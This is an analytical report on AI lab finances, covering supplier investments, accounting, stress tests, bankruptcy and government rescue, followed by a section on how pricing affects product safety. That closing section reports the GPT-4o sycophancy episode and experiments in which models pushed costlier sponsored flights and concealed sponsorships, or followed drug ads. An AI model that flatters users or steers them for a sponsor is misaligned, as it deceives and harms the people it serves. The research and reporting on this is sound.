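The 45% is probably too high, since Anthropic was already an Amazon customer in 2025 and OpenAI's payments may start small. Even so, the growth rate of Amazon's cloud business is a weaker measure of the wider economy's demand for AI than it was when labs were minor customers.

### One set of notes, two values

Suppliers also gain on paper when a lab's valuation rises. At the end of March 2026, Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at about $74 billion, according to Fortune (2026). By the end of September, the stake was valued at $238.7 billion. Amazon had invested another $10 billion during those six months, so about $154 billion of the increase came from the stake's rise in value.

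Some of these gains count toward Amazon's profit, adding $16.8 billion before tax in the first quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *$960 Billion* (2026). Baker calculates that the gains made up about half of Amazon's income for the first nine months. Amazon's shares trade at about 21 times its yearly earnings, or close to 40 times excluding the gains.

Investors who look only at the first ratio will think Amazon's shares are much cheaper than they are. But Amazon reports the gains as non-operating income, so they don't inflate its sales or its operating income, which was $28.1 billion in the third quarter.

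A supplier could also raise the reported value of its old shares by buying a few new ones at a high price, so it matters who else paid that price. In Anthropic's $65 billion round in May, cloud companies supplied $15 billion, so at least three quarters came from other investors. The stock market listing in November was a stronger test, and its price of $83 a share was above the $58.90 paid in May.

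Amazon's valuation has two parts, which it calculates differently. Cape Fear Advisors worked out what each implies for one ordinary Anthropic share:

| Holding on 30 September 2026 | Total value | Value per share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred shares, valued by Amazon | $92.5 billion | $56.40 |
| Convertible notes, valued by Amazon | $146.2 billion | $79.44 |
| The same notes, valued by Anthropic | $130.5 billion | $70.91 |

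Amazon changes the value of its preferred shares only when it can observe a new price, most recently from the May round. It revalues the notes every quarter, taking expected share sales into account. At the notes' price, the preferred shares would have been worth about $130 billion.

The $15.7 billion gap between Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the notes is harder to explain. Anthropic owes the notes, so its valuation reflects its own credit risk and would normally differ somewhat from Amazon's. Neither company has explained why the gap is so large. The listing price was above both valuations and closer to Amazon's, but investors set it seven weeks later, so it doesn't show which valuation was better in September.

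Anthropic counts the notes as a debt, so it reports a loss when they gain value. They can convert into about 1.84 billion shares, so each $1 rise in the share price adds about $1.8 billion to the debt and to the reported loss. Rises in the notes' value produced a charge of $94.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 90% of the company's net loss. If Anthropic valued the notes at the listing price, it would have to report another $22 billion in losses.

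If Anthropic's shares collapsed, it would report a large accounting gain on the notes in an otherwise terrible year. Similarly, a $34 billion accounting charge made up most of its $42 billion net loss in 2025, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026).

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI affects its profit in a third way, because Microsoft records a share of OpenAI's losses as its own. The stake added $207 million to Microsoft's net income in the September 2026 quarter, after reducing it by $3.1 billion a year earlier, according to *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026). Differences between Amazon's and Microsoft's profits therefore partly reflect different accounting methods.

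### What the filings disclose

Cape Fear Advisors also compared Anthropic's prospectus with everything its suppliers, investors and landlords had filed with US regulators in 2026. It found 18 relationships, counting Google's stake in Anthropic and its cloud contract separately.

| Who names the other company | Relationships | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both sides | 4 | Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale, SpaceX |
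| Only Anthropic | 8 | Nvidia |
| Only the partner | 4 | Akamai |
| Neither side | 2 | CoreWeave |

At least one side publicly names the other in 16 of these 18 relationships, and CoreWeave announced its Anthropic contract in a press release. But when only one side names the other, outsiders have a harder time checking that side's figures.

A contract can matter a lot to one company and little to the other, which partly explains why companies don't always name each other. Anthropic has promised to pay Akamai, which runs servers around the world, about $11.6 billion over seven years. The average yearly payment equals 39% of Akamai's yearly revenue, but the total is only about 1.3% of Anthropic's commitments, and Anthropic's prospectus doesn't name Akamai. Google's parent, Alphabet, has a far larger contract with Anthropic, but it is worth about 4% of Alphabet's yearly revenue, and Alphabet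 refers to its customer only as "a private company".

The rules on related parties, meaning people and companies with close ties to the filer, leave another gap. The prospectus sections on major holders and related parties cover owners of voting shares. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, so those sections leave out two of Anthropic's most important relationships, though Anthropic describes both elsewhere in the prospectus.

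Regulators can ask for more disclosure in individual cases. In May 2026, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its Anthropic agreement as a material contract, meaning one important enough for investors to read.

In October 2025, Morgan Stanley analysts wrote that investors needed more information about suppliers that fund their customers, according to Reportify's *AI* (2025). Two months later, the head of banking supervision at Germany's financial regulator said ties between AI firms were hard to see from outside, according to PYMNTS's *German Regulator Warns of Risks From Muddied Ties Between AI Firms*.

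Requiring companies to name each other would help only a little, because readers can already identify most partners. Each supplier could instead publish its yearly sales to every large customer it has invested in or guaranteed, next to that year's cash investment and any outstanding guarantees. In the chipmaker example, an investor would see $10 billion of investment beside $10 billion of sales. Suppliers might object that this would reveal confidential terms, but yearly totals needn't disclose the price of a chip. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 already separated what it paid Microsoft from what Microsoft paid it.

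Regulators could also extend the related-party rules to large non-voting shareholders. That would probably cover Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic, but it could miss Nvidia's stake in OpenAI, because $30 billion bought less than 4% of the company. A rule based on the dollar amount invested would include Nvidia's stake.

Neither change would fully reveal a loop that runs through a third company, like the one from Nvidia through Anthropic and Microsoft back to Nvidia. Microsoft buys chips for many customers and may not be able to say which chips Anthropic's payments funded.

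Lenders face a separate risk that companies might pledge the same asset more than once, which the BIS warned about in its annual report in June, according to Quartz (2026). To rule that out, a lender would need to see other lenders' claims on the same chips and buildings. A table of sales and investments wouldn't show those claims.

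## What happens if revenue falls short?

A lab whose revenue falls short still owes most of its compute bill, so it has to cover the gap from savings or new money. Anthropic has enough cash to get through at least one very bad year, and probably several. OpenAI is losing much more money and will need new investors within a few years, even if it meets its targets.

### A stress test of Anthropic

According to EconoTimes, Anthropic has committed to spend $70.7 billion on compute in the twelve months to 30 September 2027. A full year of revenue at its third-quarter rate would be $67.8 billion, which wouldn't quite cover those commitments or leave anything for salaries.

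The test below compares three levels of revenue for those twelve months. It rests on four assumptions:

- **Compute.** Anthropic pays the full $70.7 billion and buys nothing more. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, its commitments average $117 billion a year, as in its filing.
- **Other costs.** These start at $22.7 billion a year, which is four times their third-quarter level without the non-cash donation charges. They grow half as fast as revenue.
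- **Cash.** Anthropic starts with $265 billion. It had $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September. Anthropic then received $91.6 billion from its stock market listing, before fees, and another $26.0 billion from seven suppliers that bought shares at the same price, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.
- **Later revenue.** After the first year, revenue stays flat.

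| Revenue compared with the third-quarter pace | First-year revenue | Compute | Other costs | First-year result | Money left at the end of 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No growth | $67.8 billion | $70.7 billion | $22.7 billion | –$25.6 billion | $5 billion |
| 50% higher | $101.7 billion | $70.7 billion | $28.4 billion | +$2.6 billion | $125 billion |
| 150% higher | $169.6 billion | $70.7 billion | $39.7 billion | +$59.2 billion | $365 billion |

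Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by about 17% a quarter to reach the middle row and about 40% a quarter to reach the bottom row. It grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026).

Anthropic could pay all of the first year's bills (the top row) with no sales and still have about $170 billion, though lenders might withdraw some of the unused credit in that situation. The risk is greater in later years, when the annual compute bill rises above $100 billion. If revenue didn't grow, Anthropic would have almost nothing left by the end of 2030. If revenue fell 20% below the third-quarter pace and stayed there, the money would run out around the middle of 2030.

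Revenue growth affects the results most. Each additional ten percentage points of growth in the first year adds about $5.6 billion to that year's result and about $24 billion to the money left at the end of 2030. A 10% change in other costs shifts the annual result by only $2.3 billion at the start.

The first-year surplus in the middle row, $2.6 billion, is the result most easily reversed because it is so close to zero. The $70.7 billion probably leaves out about $17 billion that Anthropic would pay SpaceX if it kept that company's chips all year. Including that payment turns the surplus into a shortfall of about $14 billion. To break even, Anthropic would then need revenue about 75% above the third-quarter pace, instead of 45%.

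The long-run figures could be wrong in either direction. About a quarter of the payments due after September 2027 depend on conditions or can be terminated. If Anthropic never had to make them, it would have roughly $100 billion left in 2030 even with no growth. But the test leaves out another $150–175 billion of expected payments, mostly for Google chips.

Anthropic could also cut spending if sales stalled, but its largest cost, computing power, is the hardest to cut. Tully added up $630 billion of compute deals in the October filing and found that Anthropic couldn't cancel 70% of them.

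### How far OpenAI is below its target

The Wall Street Journal reported on 3 December that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. One source said this was about 20% below the company's internal forecast, which implies a forecast of about $62.5 billion. Spending by both consumers and businesses had grown less than OpenAI hoped, according to a Korean account of the Journal's article (박, 2026, *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*). The Journal's sources blamed the weak reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2.

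OpenAI declined to explain how it calculates its annualized revenue (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). A company can base such a figure on a quarter, a month or a single day, so a small change between September and November may mean little. A 20% gap from OpenAI's own forecast is harder to dismiss, as long as the company calculated the forecast and the reported figure the same way.

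Too little information is public to repeat the Anthropic test for OpenAI, but OpenAI's cash forecasts allow a rough version. OpenAI had more than $130 billion in cash at the end of September. The $11 billion it raised in November should roughly cover what it burns in the fourth quarter, so it will probably start 2027 with about $130 billion. It expects to burn $40 billion in 2027, and its July forecast implies that it will burn about $64 billion a year from 2028 to 2030.

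On those forecasts, OpenAI would run out of money around May 2029. If its revenue stayed $12.5 billion a year below plan and it couldn't cut costs, it would run out about the beginning of 2029, only a few months earlier. This estimate may overstate the effect of the shortfall, because the $40 billion forecast dates from early December and may already include weaker sales.

OpenAI's commitments are also larger than Anthropic's relative to sales. The Journal put them at about $750 billion through the end of the decade, or 15 times OpenAI's annualized revenue. Anthropic's commitments through 2030 are less than seven times its annualized third-quarter revenue. OpenAI hasn't published a list of its contracts, so its total may include purchases it could still cancel.

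### Is a shortfall likely?

Two flat months are weak evidence that OpenAI's growth has ended, because its revenue has tended to rise in jumps. Muppidi's *OpenAI Tops $25 Billion in Annualized Revenue as Anthropic Narrows Gap* puts its annualized revenue at $21.4 billion at the end of 2025 and $25 billion in February. By August it was above $40 billion, after rising more than 20% in July. A new model or product could produce another jump.

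Forecasts based on past growth have also held up fairly well. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) found that OpenAI's annualized revenue had grown 3.2-fold a year since the end of 2023. Its forecast that this revenue would pass $20 billion by the end of 2025 was correct. At the same growth rate from August 2025, annualized revenue would have reached about $56 billion in November 2026, so OpenAI was only about 10% below the trend after two bad months.

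OpenAI is also losing less for each dollar it earns. Its adjusted operating loss fell from 150% of revenue in the second quarter to 109% in the third, according to 杨's *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标* (2026). Anthropic sold far more in 2026 than it had planned for.

Falling prices could cause a shortfall. Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push* reports that an index of the prices of leading US models fell by almost a quarter in about a month last summer, and attributes part of the pressure to cheaper Chinese rivals. After a 25% price cut, a lab has to sell a third more tokens to keep its revenue the same. Labs have sold enough extra tokens so far, but their commitments require revenue to grow.

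Competition is also getting stronger. Google's Neon model gained users on OpenRouter after its release in late November, and Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, in early December. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, told staff in July that some customers had run up very high bills with Anthropic's Claude Code and were looking for an alternative. Taylor works for a competitor, and Anthropic's revenue still grew quickly that quarter. But if those customers moved to OpenAI, they could later leave it for a cheaper supplier too.

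Anthropic's growth has already slowed, though from a rate it could never have sustained. Mowshowitz expected it to pick up again in the fourth quarter. Investors seem to agree, since Anthropic's shares were trading 45% above their listing price on 4 December. A high share price is poor evidence about future sales, but it makes a shortfall easier to survive because the company can raise the same amount of money by selling fewer shares.

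The effect of a revenue shortfall depends largely on whether customers switch labs or spend less overall. If they leave OpenAI for Anthropic, the industry still needs about the same number of chips, and Anthropic might even rent OpenAI's spare capacity. If falling prices reduce revenue at every lab, they will all have too much capacity at once. Current evidence better fits customers switching labs, because OpenAI's slowdown followed a disappointing model while at least one rival gained users.

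### From missed sales to default

A lab that can't afford its commitments would probably start by asking suppliers for easier terms. If it owed $10 billion a year for five years and paid the same $50 billion over eight years instead, the delay would cost the supplier about $4 billion at 8% interest, or 10% of the contract's present value. A supplier that built a data centre for one lab may accept that, because it could lose much more if the lab went bankrupt. It might ask for shares or a longer contract in return.

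A lab could rent out computing capacity it doesn't need, if its contracts allow that. If it pays $10 billion a year for spare chips and rents them out for $8 billion, it loses $2 billion a year. In an industry-wide slump, the chips might bring in only $3 billion, and the lab would lose $7 billion.

A lab could also sell more shares, but this gets harder as its prospects worsen. OpenAI had already lowered the valuation and the amount it was seeking before its latest $20 billion round, and Forlini writes that it was still struggling to complete the round. Investors putting in $20 billion would get 1.6% of the company if its valuation, including the new money, were $1.25 trillion, and 8% if it were $250 billion.

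If a lab were struggling, its suppliers would probably be the most likely to rescue it because, unlike other shareholders, they would also be protecting their own sales. Seven suppliers bought Anthropic's shares in November, when it had no urgent need for cash. But a supplier losing money on several labs at once could have little money left to invest.

If none of this worked, a US lab would probably file for Chapter 11 bankruptcy. Creditors then have to stop collecting debts while the company reorganises. With a judge's approval, the lab can keep the contracts it wants and abandon the rest. A supplier whose contract it abandons can claim damages, but usually has to share whatever money is left with other creditors.

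US law also limits what a landlord can claim for future rent. The limit is one year's rent or 15% of the remaining lease, whichever is greater, up to three years' rent. If a lab abandoned a building with 18 years left on the lease at $1 billion a year, the landlord could claim about $2.7 billion of the $18 billion, plus any overdue rent. The limit generally doesn't apply to chip leases or cloud service contracts, and it doesn't necessarily protect another company that guaranteed the rent.

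### Which suppliers would lose most?

Some suppliers could easily survive without a particular lab, while others depend on one lab for much of their business. The table compares the average yearly value of Anthropic's commitments to each supplier with that supplier's yearly revenue, as calculated by Cape Fear Advisors.

| Supplier | Lab | Exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nscale | Anthropic | Commitments equal to about 23 times its revenue |
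| SpaceX | Anthropic | 63% of its revenue |
| Broadcom | Anthropic | 39% of its revenue, plus a debt guarantee of up to $29 billion |
| Akamai | Anthropic | 39% of its revenue |
| Oracle | OpenAI | About 45% of its $664 billion of contracted future revenue |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | $30 billion of shares, plus guarantees of up to $105 billion |

Nscale's figure is so high because it is a young company that still has to build most of the capacity it has promised. If Anthropic dropped the contract now, Nscale would lose its expected growth but relatively little present revenue. The danger grows as Nscale borrows and builds, because if Anthropic defaulted after Nscale had paid for the chips, Nscale would be left with the debt and no customer large enough to replace Anthropic.

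Oracle is further along, and its OpenAI contract averages $60 billion a year. If OpenAI paid 20% less, Oracle would lose $12 billion a year, more than a third of the $32 billion in operating cash its whole business generated in fiscal 2026. Oracle would still have to pay rent on its data centres and interest on its debt. If it couldn't, the loss would pass to companies such as the developer in New Mexico, and then to the 20 or so banks that lent it $18 billion. The banks would lose an average of about $900 million each if the loans became worthless, which is unlikely because the site would still have some value.

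A guarantee only moves the loss to a stronger company. For example, Broadcom might have to pay the lenders who financed Anthropic's leased chips just as it was losing Anthropic as a customer.

Several suppliers also depend on more than one lab. CoreWeave has a deal with Anthropic reported at $6.8 billion, on top of its larger contracts with OpenAI. Its shares fell 12% on 4 December, after the Journal's report. Nvidia's fell 8%, though its chief executive's Senate hearing the day before probably contributed. Investors were reacting to a revenue forecast that OpenAI may still meet a few months late. At that point, OpenAI hadn't missed a payment or reduced an order.

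The largest cloud companies depend much less on payments from Anthropic, but they own large stakes in it. Amazon, for example, could lose more as an investor than as a supplier.

### What central banks and the IMF expect

Official bodies worry more about a fall in share prices and losses on debt than about any one lab. In January 2026, the International Monetary Fund estimated that if AI shares fell moderately and borrowing became harder, global growth would be 0.4 percentage points lower. With world output of about $120 trillion, that is roughly half a trillion dollars in a year, which would be a serious slowdown but much milder than the 2008 crisis.

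Falling share prices affect the wider economy because households spend less when their savings lose value, and companies invest less when they can't raise money cheaply. A run of disappointing results could cause prices to fall even if no lab defaults, if investors had expected much faster growth.

The Bank of England's December 2025 *Financial Stability Report* cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years. About half of that would come from outside the large technology companies, mostly as debt, which would mean some $500 billion of outside funding a year. The US Federal Reserve's comparison with the telecom boom followed in November 2026.

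These reports are better at describing how losses could spread than at estimating how likely those losses are. The IMF assumes a fall in share prices and calculates the damage, so its 0.4-point figure is not a forecast. The figure also dates from January, before most of this year's borrowing, so a similar fall today could cause larger losses for lenders.

The amounts still look manageable for the banking system if the losses come one at a time. A fall in chip prices everywhere would be harder to manage. Lenders who repossessed chips from a bankrupt cloud company would have to sell them while other lenders were doing the same, and each sale would lower the value of the chips behind the remaining loans.

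### Should governments guarantee or rescue labs?

The argument over government support intensified on 5 November 2025, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said at a Wall Street Journal event that a federal "backstop" (a promise to cover losses) could make it easier to finance chips. She withdrew the remark within hours and said OpenAI wasn't seeking a backstop.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, replied the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He said the United States had at least five major frontier labs, so if one failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers shouldn't bail out companies that make bad decisions.

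OpenAI had nonetheless asked for other kinds of help. In a letter to the White House that October, it proposed extending a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, servers and parts of the electricity grid. A tax credit costs the government money whether or not the project succeeds, while a guarantee does so only if the borrower defaults. Both shift some of the cost or risk of a private investment to taxpayers.

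A guarantee can be valuable to the borrower even if the government never pays out. Suppose it reduced the interest rate on $18 billion of data-centre loans from 7% to 5%. The developer would save $360 million a year. But lenders would have less reason to check whether the lab could fill the building, so they might finance too many data centres. This is the main economic objection to guarantees. It applies to private guarantees too, although Broadcom and Nvidia risk their own money, which gives them a reason to be careful.

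Supporters of a rescue could argue that a lab's sudden closure would harm the hospitals, companies and government agencies that use its models every day, and that the United States would lose ground to China if a leading lab's staff dispersed. Sacks's reply is persuasive if one lab fails because its competitors have better products, since customers could switch to those, but it is weaker if all the labs run short of money together. The labs share suppliers and investors, so a shock to one could make it harder for the rest to borrow.

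A government could keep a bankrupt lab's service running without rescuing its shareholders, who could still lose everything. It could lend the lab enough to operate for a few months while customers switched or a buyer took over, and insist on being repaid before other creditors. If the cost of serving existing customers were as small a share of sales as it was at Anthropic in the first half of 2026, the service could pay for itself once the lab stopped paying for research and unused capacity.

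The government could rescue a data centre without rescuing the lab that rents it. Another company can use the building, its power connection and perhaps its chips. If the government guaranteed the data centre's debts, it could recover some of the money by finding a new tenant, as Google or Broadcom would at the sites they support. The case for helping to finish a nearly complete site is stronger than for paying a lab's research costs.

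### What happens to a failing lab's models and staff?

A lab's model weights are among its most valuable assets, and they lose value quickly as rivals release better models. Creditors would therefore want them sold quickly to the highest bidder, which might be another lab, a cloud company or a foreign investor. The US government can block foreign purchases on national security grounds, but it would have less reason to stop an American buyer with weak safety practices.

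The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX set a small precedent for how bankruptcy can redistribute stakes in AI companies. In 2024, FTX's administrators sold most of its Anthropic shares for about $884 million. A company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, bought more than half of them. The shares gave buyers no control over Anthropic's models. Selling a model's weights would be a much more serious matter, because the new owner could remove the model's safeguards or release the weights publicly.

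A model's weights are also easier to steal than a factory, and because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place, the lab may not notice. The risk would probably rise during a bankruptcy, when the company was cutting its budget and the engineers who guard its systems were looking for other jobs. The lab would have to keep guarding the weights until it had handed over or deleted every copy, even if it had no customers left.

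Staff can leave a lab much faster than a court can arrange a sale. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened within days to move to Microsoft. OpenAI wasn't bankrupt, and most of them wanted Altman back, but the episode suggests that a lab's research team could move to a rival almost as a group, leaving the lab with too few people who understood its models.

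Safety researchers might find new jobs just as easily, but their work could be harder to transfer. It includes records of dangerous behaviour, test results, and monitoring of models that customers are still using. A buyer that wanted only the weights and the programmers might not want to pay for this work. The buyer also wouldn't automatically inherit the old lab's voluntary safety promises, although any legal requirements for developers would still apply.

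A lab could prepare for this while it is still rich. US nuclear operators have to set aside money to dismantle their reactors, so the work doesn't depend on the company's finances when a plant closes. A lab could put money in a separate trust to keep its security and safety staff for a year after a bankruptcy. Keeping 500 people at $1 million each, including retention bonuses, would cost $500 million, or about 0.2% of the money Anthropic has available in the stress test. The trust would have to be out of creditors' reach, and the lab would have to agree in advance who could order the deletion of its weights.

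## Does the way users are charged make products less safe?

A lab that needs more money can try to earn more from its existing users. Sometimes that means making the product better, but a lab could also earn more from a chatbot that flatters people, steers them towards a sponsor or takes longer than necessary over a task. In experiments, models have favoured a sponsor over the user under some conditions. There is much less evidence that any lab has made a product less safe in order to raise its revenue.

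### What each charge rewards

A lab earns money from a subscription for as long as the customer keeps paying, so it has an incentive to keep customers subscribed. Accurate answers do that, but flattery may too, and so may a chatbot that a lonely person comes to treat as a friend. Subscriptions don't reward the lab for heavy use, since light users cost less to serve.

The flat fee also gives labs a reason to provide cheaper answers. Suppose an answer costs two cents from a lab's best model and 0.2 cents from a small one. A subscriber who asks 600 questions a month costs the lab $12 on the best model and $1.20 on the small one, but pays $20 either way. The small model may do just as well on most questions. The danger is with questions that look simple but aren't, such as whether someone can take two medicines together, because the user never sees what the better model would have answered.

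Advertising gives AI companies a reason to prolong conversations, which leaves room for more ads, and to influence what people buy. The incentive to influence purchases is stronger when advertisers pay for results instead of views. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that most ChatGPT ad campaigns used bids per click or bids aimed at an outcome such as a sale. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user with trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore causes such as stress or habits, while an assistant with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell.

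When labs charge by the token, they earn more from longer jobs. The bug fix priced earlier took an agent 60 requests and cost $3.13 on Opus 5.5 with caching. If the agent had needed 90 requests to reach the same result, the bill would have been $5.73. The cost rises 83% for 50% more requests because the agent resends a longer record each time. Extra steps aren't necessarily padding, since some catch mistakes. But each step also gives an agent with access to a company's files another chance to damage something.

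A lab that is short of compute gains little from padding its answers, because it could sell the same tokens to another customer. Anthropic was short of compute in the third quarter of 2026. The incentive to pad would be stronger at a lab with idle chips that it had to pay for anyway.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

The best-documented case of a lab releasing a sycophantic model, one that tries to please users even when that is bad for them, is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

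OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what probably went wrong. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, an automated system scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

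OpenAI's checks before the release didn't stop the update. The model did well on automated tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the update.

The episode is strong evidence that training a model on user approval can make it worse while users' ratings improve, but it is weak evidence about revenue motives. OpenAI didn't discuss revenue in its account, and ChatGPT had no ads at the time. A company that cared only about helping people might also train on ratings, since a thumbs-down often means that something went wrong. But OpenAI was selling subscriptions, so a model that users liked more was also good for business, and outsiders can't separate the two motives.

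OpenAI withdrew a version that test users had liked, which suggests that short-term approval wasn't its only concern, though public criticism also gave it a reason to act quickly. A slightly less flattering version might have stayed in use. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when users respond well.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that flattery could help a lab keep customers. In two experiments with 1,604 people, some participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. People who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments measured what people said after brief use, so they don't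 show whether flattery keeps subscribers paying for months.

### What models do for a sponsor

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. Each model was told that the site earned commission from certain airlines and was asked, but not ordered, to prioritise their flights. When a user asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. In 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user, 18 of the 23 models chose the sponsored flight more than half the time.

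In another test, the user asked to book a particular flight that wasn't sponsored. The researchers counted how often the model brought up a sponsored alternative, and how often it then failed to mention the sponsorship. The table gives results for five of the models.

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Left out the sponsorship when suggesting an alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
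| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely of the five to recommend the expensive flight but the most likely to leave out the sponsorship, so a lab can't judge a model by one of these measures alone. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, but a model could still mislead users by choosing which true facts to mention.

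The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64% on average) than to those who seemed poor (49%). Telling a model to serve only the customer usually made it recommend the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 often still recommended it more than 90% of the time. In a separate test of harmful products, GPT-5.1 recommended a predatory loan 71% of the time.

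These results show what a model may do if a company asks it to favour sponsors, but they aren't evidence that OpenAI or any other lab gives its own chatbot such instructions. The labs have also released newer models since. The most direct risk is on shopping and travel sites, where a business that earns commissions writes the chatbot's instructions.

An ad can also influence a model that has no instructions to favour anyone. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave 12 models, including some from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, 33 clinical cases written by doctors. They sometimes placed a real, clearly labelled drug ad just before the case, and they analysed 258,559 answers. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that the models chose the advertised drug in 47.6% of answers when they saw the ad and 35% when they didn't. In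 four cases, the ad raised that share from zero to 100%.

The shift was often between treatments that were all appropriate, and the ads didn't clearly increase recommendations of plainly inferior drugs, which limits the medical danger. A patient could still end up with a more expensive drug for no good reason, although the study didn't measure costs or what patients did.

ChatGPT's ads appear below an answer, so the Mount Sinai experiment doesn't reproduce how they normally work. But users can share an ad with ChatGPT through the "Ask ChatGPT" feature and ask questions about it. OpenAI says later chats can refer to that conversation if the user has turned on chat history. An ad can therefore enter the model's input, and the experiment's result is a good reason to test what happens when one does.

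People may not notice when a chatbot puts ads inside its answers. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that did this and tested it on 179 people, who often missed the ads and sometimes preferred answers that didn't disclose them. The ads only slightly affected the model's performance.

### Can customers check what they pay for?

A customer who pays by the token usually relies on the lab to count the tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can produce the same text from different numbers of tokens. It might write "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". A dishonest company could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the word. The customer receives the same text either way and can't tell how many tokens the model used.

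One safeguard would be to require the company to publish the probability of each token the model could have written, so that an odd way of splitting a word would look suspicious. The researchers proved that finding the longest believable split is computationally hard, but they built a shortcut that finds a longer one often enough to earn more than it costs to run. They tested it on Llama, Gemma and Ministral models. The work shows that overcharging is possible and profitable, but gives no evidence that a lab does it.

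Each overcharge would be easy to miss. The bug fix uses 30,000 output tokens, which cost 60 cents on Opus 5.5. Overcounting them by 5% would add only three cents, but a lab could collect that on every job.

The researchers propose charging by the character instead. "Damascus" has eight characters however the model splits it, so the company would gain nothing by misreporting the split. It would still earn more from longer answers. Charging by the character also wouldn't help with hidden reasoning that the company bills for, because customers can't count characters they can't see. Other researchers have developed ways to check for padding in hidden reasoning, and to check whether a company is running a cheaper model than the one it charges for.

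### Do OpenAI and Anthropic keep their promises about ads?

OpenAI promised to label ads, keep them separate from answers and never let them influence what ChatGPT recommends. Outside tests support the parts of the promise that users can see. SE Ranking, which sells search-marketing software, ran 50,006 commercial prompts through ChatGPT in the United States on 23 July 2026. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) reports that every ad appeared below the answer, and that the answer cited the advertiser's website in only 3.63% of cases.

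One would expect a low citation rate if ads didn't affect answers, but a low rate doesn't rule out a small effect. A better test would compare answers to the same questions from accounts with and without ads.

The same test raises doubts about another promise, that ads would not appear near health, mental health or politics. ChatGPT showed ads on 28.69% of the healthcare prompts and 28.76% of those about news and politics. Google's AI Mode, the chatbot in its search engine, showed them on 2.64% and 6.8%.

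This may not be a breach. All the prompts were commercial, and many in the news category were about newspaper subscriptions. OpenAI's help page also says "personal health", which is narrower than the "health" in its original principles. A request for the best electric toothbrush might count as healthcare in SE Ranking's test but not under OpenAI's rule. OpenAI could make the promise easier to check by publishing examples of conversations the rule does and doesn't cover.

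An academic audit also found that ChatGPT's ads were clearly separate from its answers. Lurie and colleagues collected 3,602 ads using 91 simulated accounts, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Accounts representing lower-income users were more likely to get ads. The odds of getting an ad fell by 2% for each additional $1,000 of household income, so a $30,000 difference would lower them by about 45%. The researchers couldn't tell why, and OpenAI may not have intended it. Still, if the pattern holds for real users, any harm from ads would fall more heavily on poorer people.

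OpenAI's own evidence is harder to assess. A March update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and low rates of people dismissing ads, but gave no figures. Trust would also be a poor measure of hidden influence, since people who don't notice an ad have no reason to lose trust.

Outsiders can't check the most important promises. OpenAI's head of advertising told reporters that paid placements have no bearing on the core model, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI also promises not to optimise ChatGPT for time spent. To verify either claim, an auditor would need to know what OpenAI rewards in training and what it measures when it compares new versions. In 2025 those comparisons included "usage patterns", which could mean how often people return, which features they use, or something else.

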